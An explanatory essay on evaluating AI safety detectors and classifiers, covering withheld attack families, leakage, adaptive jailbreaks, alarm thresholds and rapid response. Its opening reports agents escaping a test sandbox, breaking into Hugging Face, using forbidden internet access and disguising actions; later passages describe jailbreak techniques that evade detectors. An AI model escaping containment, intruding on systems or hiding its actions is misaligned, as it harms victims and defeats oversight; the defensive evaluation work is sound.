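The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows what raised the alarm when agents took serious unauthorised action. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models when agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI set out how it noticed the agents' activity in a technical report that August:

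| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to the tests and let them continue |
| 5 July | An internal software service had stopped working | Responders found that an intruder had taken control of it, and made repairs; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer |
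| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving user identities | OpenAI investigated and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | Login details that the agents had taken matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI doesn't credit any of these steps to reading the models' internals. The agents' actions on its systems triggered its own alerts, and it learned of the break-in from the victim's announcement. The incident isn't evidence that monitoring internals would have failed, because the account of the detection includes no attempt to do so.

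Written reasoning became important when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had managed to disguise some of their actions, though only on a small scale. METR didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings.

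OpenAI's plans include more monitoring of written reasoning, but earlier detection may not be enough. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and cases of forbidden internet access. An alarm based on activations would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the tests.

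## Testing a defence on attack families withheld from its design

A builder can't test a safeguard on attacks that don't exist yet, but can imitate new attacks by withholding some known attack families from the design and testing on them afterwards. This gives much better evidence than testing on new prompts of a familiar kind, but only if nothing about the withheld attacks influences the design.

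### The order of work

An attack family is a group of attacks that work in the same way. Requests translated into another language form one family, for example, and prompts that a second language model refines over many attempts form another. The test has five steps:

1. Group the known attacks into families by how they work, before seeing how the defence does on any of them.
2. Divide the families into three sets: design families for training, tuning families for choosing settings, and final families for the test.
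3. Freeze the defence, including its layer and any alarm threshold, along with the rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded.
4. Run the final families once.
5. Report the attack success rate for every family, and say which was worst.

The builder has to group attacks into families before seeing the results, because otherwise they could hide a failure by merging its family with easier ones. Tuning needs its own families, since choosing between versions of a defence by their results also shapes the defence. Casper and colleagues, for example, chose a layer partly by its robustness. If the defence fails the final test and the builder repairs it, the families that exposed the failure become part of the design set, and the next test needs new ones.

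Here is an invented example:

| Attack family | Used for | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Design | 5% |
| Translated requests | Design | 8% |
| Prompts refined by another model | Tuning | 10% |
| Long conversations | Final test only | 45% |
| Average | | 17% |

The defence works well on the three attack families the builder had worked with, where the average is under 8%, and badly on the only one that tests whether it generalises. The overall average of 17% obscures this difference and makes the defence look fairly good with some weaknesses. It also depends on how many familiar families the builder includes. Adding six more at 8% each would lower it to 11.6% without any change to the defence.

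A detector's average can hide its failure on nearly every attack in one family. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internals, on 12 attack families and four language models. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of harmless and harmful reference prompts. On Llama 3 8B, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on average. It caught 95.6% of attacks in its best family and 0.2% in its worst, in which the attacker adds a string of characters to the request. A simple check for improbable text caught every prompt in that family, though it averaged 23.3% overall.

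Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of MTK's 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts of the kind it had missed. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. The 100% does not measure detection of unforeseen attacks, because the family was now part of the defence's design. On Mistral 7B, the same change reduced detection of the added family from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A builder who repairs a defence therefore has to test it on every family again.

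### Why the family counts and not the prompt

Prompts in one attack family rely on the same weakness, so they tend to succeed or fail together. MTK detected one of the 500 prompts with added strings on Llama 3 and all 500 on Mistral, so each set of 500 results is closer to one independent observation than to 500. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only the reference prompts, the detection rate for the same 500 attack prompts on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%.

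All 500 prompts also contained the same harmful request, so the failure might have been specific to that request. To check, the researchers built 850 prompts with different requests. On Llama 3, MTK caught 96.9% of them without the added strings but 0.7% with them, so this kind of attack hid requests that the detector could otherwise recognise.

Suppose a builder makes 100 independent attempts from one attack family and none succeeds. By the 3/n rule, that family's success rate is below roughly 3%, with 95% confidence. A thousand attempts without a success would lower the bound to about 0.3%. Neither result gives any information about the success rate of another family, because all the attempts came from the first.

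To say something about new families, the builder would have to count families instead. Suppose k withheld families are a random sample of all families, and the defence stops every one of them. If a share q of all families would defeat it, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^k. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on q of

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If a defence stops all four attack families withheld from its design, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of families that could beat it is 53%. With 12 families the bound is 22%, and getting it below 10% takes 29. These bounds are optimistic because published attacks aren't a random sample of future ones, and people will invent some future attacks specifically to get past current defences.

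Error bars can conceal this problem. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling prompts within the families they had, and they note that such intervals don't measure performance on unseen families. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) resamples whole groups of related sessions instead of single sessions. This avoids treating near-copies as independent evidence, but it can't account for a family missing from the data.

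### How the answer leaks into the test

Information about a withheld family most commonly leaks into a defence when the builder uses test results to tune it. Suppose ten versions of a defence all have a true attack success rate of 20% on the withheld family, and the builder tests each on 100 prompts. If the results vary independently, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 14% by chance. A builder who keeps that version and reports its score understates the risk by about six points, even though none of the prompts was in the training data.

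This leak can occur even through a random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. MTK's published settings include one seed for each of four language models. Tehabsim and colleagues compared each published seed with about 50 others for the same model. Ranked by average AUROC, the published seed came first for three models and second for the fourth. Seeds picked at random would do that well less than once in a million tries. The researchers draw no conclusion about why MTK's developers chose these seeds, but the published scores aren't typical of the method.

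Test cases can also end up in the training data, especially when both come from public collections. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checks for this by comparing one detector's published training data with the benchmark on which the detector had been praised.

Attack families with different names can be nearly the same. Three of the 12 families in *Beyond AUROC* are persuasive rewordings that differ only in which language model wrote them. Training a defence on two of these and withholding the third would hardly test it on a new kind of attack. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own detector, includes a search for near-duplicate prompts across its 16 collections and a control with random labels, on which a detector should do no better than chance unless there is leakage. But a search for similar wording won't find attacks that look different but exploit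 the same weakness, so somebody still has to judge how each attack works.

A third leak comes from harmful topics that all the families share. If every family uses the same 50 harmful requests, a detector can learn to recognise their topics and will seem to transfer to any new attack that uses them. The builder can check for this by withholding some topics as well as some families, then testing all four combinations of known or new family with known or new topic. A defence that stops new attacks on known topics but not on new topics has mainly learned the topics. That may be acceptable for a service whose operator is concerned only with a short list of harms, but it doesn't protect against harms outside that list.

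Using the same judge to select the best version of a defence and to score the final test can also bias the result. The judge is usually a language model that decides whether a reply is harmful, and the selected version may score well only because of the judge's mistakes. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) recommend a separate judge for the final test. They also tested judges on three kinds of difficult reply: ones that refuse and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful replies to a different request. Many judges from earlier studies did poorly.

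A separate judge can also be wrong. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that HarmBench's judge had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter standard of actionable harm. They therefore reported how many attack prompts each detector caught and made no claim about how much harm it prevented.

### From altered pictures to jailbreaks

Researchers studying image classifiers dealt with this problem first. Their standard defence was adversarial training against an attack that slightly changes each pixel, and most studies then tested the classifier against the same attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark from six other attacks, including artificial snow, fog and warping, and advised developers not to train on any of them.

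They scored each classifier by its accuracy under attack, relative to the best that classifiers trained on that very attack could manage. A score of 100 means it did equally well. These are the results for adversarial training against the small pixel changes:

| Largest pixel change in training | Score on the training attack | Average score on six withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
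| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack also helped against the others up to a point, beyond which the classifier resisted the training attack better but the others less well. A builder who looked only at the middle column would choose a limit of 16. That classifier was weaker against unforeseen attacks than the one with a limit of 4, and less accurate on ordinary pictures (74.5% compared with 83.9%).

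Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rewrote the 2019 paper under the same title and made the benchmark larger. It had 19 attacks, eight for the final test and the other 11 for tuning, and the rules barred defenders from using the eight. The main score is the average accuracy over the final attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) Σ_A Acc(A),

where Acc(A) is the classifier's accuracy under attack A. One classifier with adversarial training kept 58.0% accuracy against small pixel changes but averaged only 22.3% on the withheld attacks. Its results ranged from 47.9% against an attack that overlays a wood-grain pattern to 2.5% against one that overlays coloured shapes. DINOv2, a large general-purpose image model, was far weaker against small pixel changes, at 15.3%, yet averaged 27.7% on the withheld attacks. Testing only on the familiar attack would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

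HarmBench brought large, standardised comparisons of attacks and defences to language models. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and defences against 18 attack methods, and none resisted every attack. They also trained a model to resist adversarial strings found by following its gradients. This attack then succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, one of the more robust models until then. The training helped less against attacks unlike the one it used, such as those that use another language model to refine prompts.

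HarmBench withholds harmful requests but not attack families. Developers may tune on 100 of its 510 requests and must leave the other 410 for the final test, but all 18 attack methods are public, and three of them are versions of the same gradient-based search. A low attack success rate on HarmBench is therefore evidence that a defence works on new requests, but it is evidence about new attacks only if the developer chose to withhold some of the methods when designing the defence.

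### Leaving out one family or dataset at a time

A builder with only a few attack families may not want to set several aside permanently. Leave-one-out testing trains the defence on all families but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each family. Each round produces a slightly different defence, so the test evaluates the method of building the defence. If the builder changes the method after seeing the results and runs the rounds again, all the families have influenced the design.

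Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the idea to whole datasets. He trained linear probes to recognise malicious prompts in 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 examples. They included jailbreaks, harmful requests, instructions hidden in emails and other data, and ordinary harmless text. An ordinary test mixes all the datasets and holds back a random part of each. These are the AUROC values for that test and for the version that leaves out one dataset at a time:

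| Model | Ordinary test | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

A drop from 0.996 to 0.912 means that the chance of ranking a malicious prompt below a harmless one rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. The right-hand column may be slightly too favourable, because Fomin chose each model's layer based on leave-one-out results.

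The column may also understate the probes' performance, because it pools scores from many separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. That could lower the AUROC even if every probe ranked its own test cases well. But pooling can't explain the whole decline, since a detector in use has a fixed threshold, and accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell. For Llama, it fell by 1 to 25 percentage points on the six datasets with official test data.

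In the ordinary test, the probes could use a prompt's source as a shortcut to the right answer, because eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. This is the same kind of leak as the names Alice and Bob in the tests on quirky models. A separate classifier could identify the source from Llama's activations 89.1% of the time. For example, one dataset consisted of harmless office emails from the company Enron. A probe trained partly on that dataset wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in the official test data. When the whole dataset was left out of training, the probe wrongly flagged 17.4%.

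Results for single datasets also varied between models in ways that nobody could have predicted from the ordinary test. When one dataset of attacks on AI agents was left out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of that dataset's prompts, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap.

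Withholding a dataset doesn't necessarily withhold an attack family. When Fomin leaves out one collection of jailbreaks, similar ones may remain in the others, and he notes that this makes the test too easy. A new dataset also brings new formatting and subject matter, which can cause errors even if the attacks are familiar. The drop he measured therefore combines the effects of unfamiliar attacks, formatting and subject matter. The drop that Kirch and colleagues found is closer to the effect of a new family, because they left out jailbreak methods rather than datasets.

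Some detectors perform almost as well on attack families withheld from their design. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions. The researchers left out each of four attack families in turn, and AdvGuard still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. All four families are ways to extract the system prompt, so they may well share a feature that the detector can learn from any three.

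However, the harmless prompts in that test came from the same pool as those in training. A detector could do well by flagging everything outside that pool, and would then raise false alarms on harmless prompts from other sources. The test in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* guards against this by leaving out one of seven attack families at a time, together with the harmless sessions from the same machines.

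The drop in AUROC across these studies ranges from almost zero to about 0.17, so a buyer cannot correct an ordinary test score by subtracting a standard amount. The builder has to measure the drop for each defence.

### Why a fixed withheld set is still too kind

In a withheld-family test, the attacks exist before the defence does. A real attacker can study the defence first and then choose or invent an attack. In the invented example, attackers who spread their attempts evenly over the four families would succeed 17% of the time. Once they learned which family worked, they would use only that one and succeed 45% of the time. An attacker who tried all four on the same request would do better still. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

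1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.55 ≈ 0.57.

The success rate of the most effective attack family is much more informative than the average across families, but a persistent attacker could still exceed it.

A published test set becomes less useful over time. Developers read about it, keep the ideas that score well on it and drop the others, so it gradually becomes part of everyone's design set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) anticipated this in *RobustBench*, their leaderboard of image classifiers tested with a standard set of attacks. They invited outsiders to submit results from attacks adapted to each defence, to discourage defences that worked only against the standard set.

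Language-model defences have performed far worse in adaptive tests than in fixed ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most. More recently, *Revisiting JBShield* tested JBShield, a detector based on internal representations, and found that attacks adapted to it succeeded 46% of the time on average in settings where its developers had reported 0%.

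The 12 defences, which included circuit breakers, used a wide range of techniques, so the result isn't due to one flawed idea. But Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that lengthens an attack from a minute to a week may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues also warn that the attacks' success rates aren't comparable between defences, because they followed each defence's own test procedure.

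An adaptive test needs attackers who know how the defence works and have enough time and computing power to respond to it. Nasr and colleagues also recruited human attackers through a competition with more than 500 participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring. A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, as Schwinn and Geisler's retest of circuit breakers showed.

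Some failures are accidental, such as when a mistake in the training data makes a model answer in the wrong language. These failures won't change in response to a detector, so a withheld family is a fair test if it resembles the accidents that actually happen. A scheming model is more like an attacker, because it might learn how the detector works and change its behaviour.

### What a builder can claim

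Each kind of test supports a different claim:

| Test with a good result | What the builder can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the design families | The defence works on the kinds of attack used to build it | Every other family |
| A dataset left out | It also works on prompts from that source | New families, if similar attacks were in the training data |
| A family left out, with familiar harms | It transferred to that family, at the reported rate | Other families and new harms |
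| A family and a harm both left out | It transferred to that combination | Other combinations |
| An adaptive attack | It withstood attackers with the stated knowledge and budget | Better attackers |

An adaptive test supports a stronger claim if outsiders carry it out, because a team that has built a defence may not find, or want to find, its weaknesses. *Revisiting JBShield*, for example, broke JBShield, proposed a replacement and attacked that too. The best attack on the replacement succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. This is better evidence than most defences have, but the same team designed the replacement and ran the attack. JBShield's developers had also tested it against modified attacks, and reported a 0% success rate, before it was broken.

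None of these tests supports an unqualified claim that a defence "stops unseen attacks". The builder in the invented example could accurately report that attacks succeeded 5% to 10% of the time in three families used to develop the defence, and 45% of the time in the one withheld family. The builder should add that nobody has yet tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

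## Setting the alarm threshold and handling false alarms

Tests on withheld families measure how many attacks a detector catches, but its operator also needs to know what fraction of its alarms will be real. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, ten of them bad, and its detector catches 90% of the bad ones with a 1% false-alarm rate. The operator gets 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is real.

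By the usual measure, this is an excellent detector. If the scores of harmless and bad exchanges follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.995. But AUROC ignores how rare the bad cases are. If b is the share of exchanges that are bad, t the share of those the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f).

With b at one in 100,000, the false-alarm rate has to be tiny before most alarms are worth reading. The table shows two ways to bring it down to 0.01%:

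| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.995 | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Original, higher threshold | 0.995 | 0.01% | 4 or 5 | 100 | 4% |
| Better detector | 0.9998 | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

Raising the original detector's threshold loses half of the true alarms. Keeping all nine true alarms requires a much better detector, although the two detectors' AUROC values look almost the same.

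### Choosing a threshold without examples of the failure

An operator who has no examples of a failure can't choose a threshold by how many failures it catches, but can choose one by its false-alarm rate on trusted data. The operator scores a set of harmless exchanges and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them score above it. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the MTK detector, used 200 harmless prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so about ten prompts scored above each threshold.

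Stricter false-alarm rates need far more data. At 0.01%, a sample of 10,000 harmless exchanges has on average one above the threshold, which is too few to set the threshold reliably. A million exchanges would have about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. The operator should also use exchanges that played no part in fitting the detector, since a detector tends to score the exchanges it was fitted on as unusually normal.

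This procedure controls only the false alarm rate. The share of failures it catches remains unknown, and tests on withheld families of failures give only a rough indication of it.

The false alarm rate also stays at the chosen level only while use of the service resembles the trusted data. Something new can set off an alarm even when it is harmless, as Christiano conceded about clever new ways of protecting the diamond. Suppose the threshold gives 100 false alarms per million exchanges, and then a new, harmless use grows to 1% of traffic. If the detector flags 5% of those exchanges, it adds 500 false alarms per million.

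Zhang and colleagues measured such a change with harmless prompts that look malicious, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for, while keeping the thresholds they had set on ordinary prompts. SelfDefend, which uses a language model to judge prompts, flagged 55% of these prompts. Two detectors that use a model's internal signals, HSF and GradCuff, flagged 32% and 12%, and the other five, including MTK, flagged between 2% and 9%. If such prompts made up a tenth of harmless traffic, SelfDefend's overall false-alarm rate would rise from 4% to about 9%.

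Adding misleading prompts to the training data usually reduced these false alarms, but most detectors then caught fewer jailbreaks. For example, SaP's false alarms on misleading prompts fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 73% to 41%. SelfDefend was the exception, as its false alarms fell to 26% without it catching fewer jailbreaks. MTK's 2% false alarm rate on misleading prompts doesn't show how well it handles unforeseen changes, because a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were of this kind.

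An operator can respond to such changes by resetting the threshold on recent traffic, but recent traffic isn't a trusted set. At an alarm rate of 0.01%, only about 100 exchanges in a million score above the threshold, so even ten bad ones among them would raise the threshold noticeably. An attacker who sent thousands of suspicious requests could raise it much further. Someone should therefore read a sample of the highest-scoring exchanges before the operator resets the threshold.

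### A cheap check followed by a costly one

A two-stage system first runs a check that needs little compute, usually a probe on activations, on every exchange. It sends only the suspicious exchanges to a slower, more accurate check. In the example, the first stage passes on 9 bad exchanges and 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose the second stage also catches 90% of bad exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones, and that the two stages make independent errors. About 8 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, and the second stage has run on only 1% of traffic.

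The two stages' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If both stages react to the word "toxin", the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If the second stage flags 20% of the harmless exchanges it receives, 2,000 false alarms remain, and if it repeats every mistake, all 10,000 remain. Shared misses are less of a problem. The system raises an alarm only when both stages flag an exchange, so it loses one case if they miss the same bad exchange and two if each misses a different one. But this rule also means that an attacker needs to get past only one stage to avoid an alarm.

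The second stage should therefore use different information from the first. EleutherAI's activation-based detectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so one of them would be a poor check on another. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* proposes its method as a complement to such detectors because the method doesn't use activations, but its false alarms could still be correlated with theirs.

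### Published figures from systems in use

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes its first system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Both were trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about harmful and permitted content. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successors, which are designed to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These systems target a specified harm, so their results apply to running an alarm but not to detecting unspecified failures.

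In the newest version, a linear probe reads the guarded model's activations while the model writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a shadow test that didn't affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. If ten of those exchanges were harmful, at least 490 of the refusals would be false alarms.

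The researchers compared four systems on cost, refusals and red-teaming, in which testers try to break a defence. An attack exposed a serious hole if it got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Cost relative to the first row | Real traffic refused | Serious holes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
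| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The newest system clearly saves a lot of computation, but the evidence that it is also the hardest to break is much weaker. If it were as easy to break as the system above it, 198,000 independent attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time.

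In about 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning a method that got all eight questions answered in that detail. The paid testers hadn't found one for the earlier two-stage system either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The second and third rows suggest that the two stages' errors can be far from independent. The single classifier and the later stage of the two-stage system each had a threshold set to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations when used alone. The first stage cleared about 90% of traffic, which should have removed about 90% of the false alarms if errors were independent, but refusals hardly fell. The comparison is rough because the classifiers came from different models, and some refusals may have been correct. Still, the first stage seems to have saved computation without preventing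 many false alarms.

A probe may work better as a first stage because its scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. However, the researchers measured this on jailbreak attempts, whereas false alarms depend on how much the stages agree on harmless exchanges. They also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Google's probes for Gemini support the argument about cost. Kramár and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive, which produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

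Refusals can be far more common when an operator worries more about missing harmful requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that send flagged requests to a weaker model. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked many requests it thought were probably harmless, as a "safety margin". According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

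*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests, the classifiers diverted about 8% of tasks in one general index and 35% in a test of long tasks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% when the weaker model answered the diverted questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. These higher diversion rates are consistent with the 5%, because benchmarks contain far more science than ordinary use does. A buyer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on their own traffic.

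### What an alarm should lead to

Blocking stops a failure before it does harm, but users suffer when it stops a harmless request. With the original detector, blocking makes sense only if preventing one failure is worth refusing about 1,100 harmless requests. Adding an independent second stage lowers that number to about 12. For biological weapons, even refusing 1,100 may be worthwhile. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) justifies blocking almost all biology questions at launch on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model at that time. A switch is less disruptive to the user than a refusal, but it is safe only if the weaker model can't do the same harm.

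A visible block also helps attackers, who can vary a request until it passes. Fable 5 at first had a hidden safeguard as well, which gave worse answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Within days, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and apologised. It argued in its statement that hidden safeguards can be narrower and cause very few false alarms because users can't probe them (reproduced in Willison, 2026). But users who don't know about a false alarm can't report it, so the operator loses a good source of corrections.

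Human review spares the user a wrong refusal but takes time. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing the original detector's 10,009 alarms would take about 830 hours, and reviewing the 108 left after the second stage would take about nine hours. If the exchange continues during the review, the harm may be done before anyone reads the alarm. Reviewers can also dismiss a true alarm as harmless, as OpenAI's responders did when they traced the scanning of the internal network to their own tests and let the tests continue.

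Retraining the guarded model on flagged cases is the slowest response and the hardest to undo. The cases become part of the design set, and the developer has to refit any detector that uses the model's activations. Training may also teach the model to hide the failure, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Before retraining, a developer should therefore find out what caused the alarm and set aside some of the cases for testing.

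Retraining the detector is less risky and can remove false alarms. By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's own tests, this reduced how often biology questions were switched to the weaker model by about 85%. The classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm.

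### Waiting for the first examples

An operator could instead accept that some attacks will succeed and fix each weakness quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this on three language models with six kinds of jailbreak. They gave the defender one successful example of each kind, had a language model write up to 1,000 similar prompts per kind, and trained an input classifier on these and on harmless requests. This cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and that of variants, such as Morse code in place of another cipher, by 93.6%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

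Adding all the generated prompts to the observed examples in training cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12% to about 1.3%, counting both the same kinds of attack and variants. These results are much better than those of most defences on withheld families, but the task is easier because the defender has already seen every kind of attack.

Rapid response also assumes that somebody notices the first failures. Suppose ten failures happen each day, the operator notices one in five, and a fix takes three days. On average, five failures occur up to and including the first one noticed, and another 30 before the fix is ready. That may be acceptable if each failure is a rude reply, but Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate where a single output can cause substantial harm.

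Anthropic had to use rapid response in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the suspension probably harmed users more than the bypass did.

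Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, to decide which reports need the fastest response. The scale can be used only after somebody has noticed the failure. It scores how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If an attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the severity is zero regardless of the other scores.

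A detector that raises too many false alarms to be used for blocking can still help reviewers find the first examples of a new failure, provided it responds to that failure. Reviewers who read 100 random exchanges from the original million would have about a one in 1,000 chance of seeing any of the ten bad ones. If they read the roughly 105 exchanges above the higher threshold, they would find four or five.
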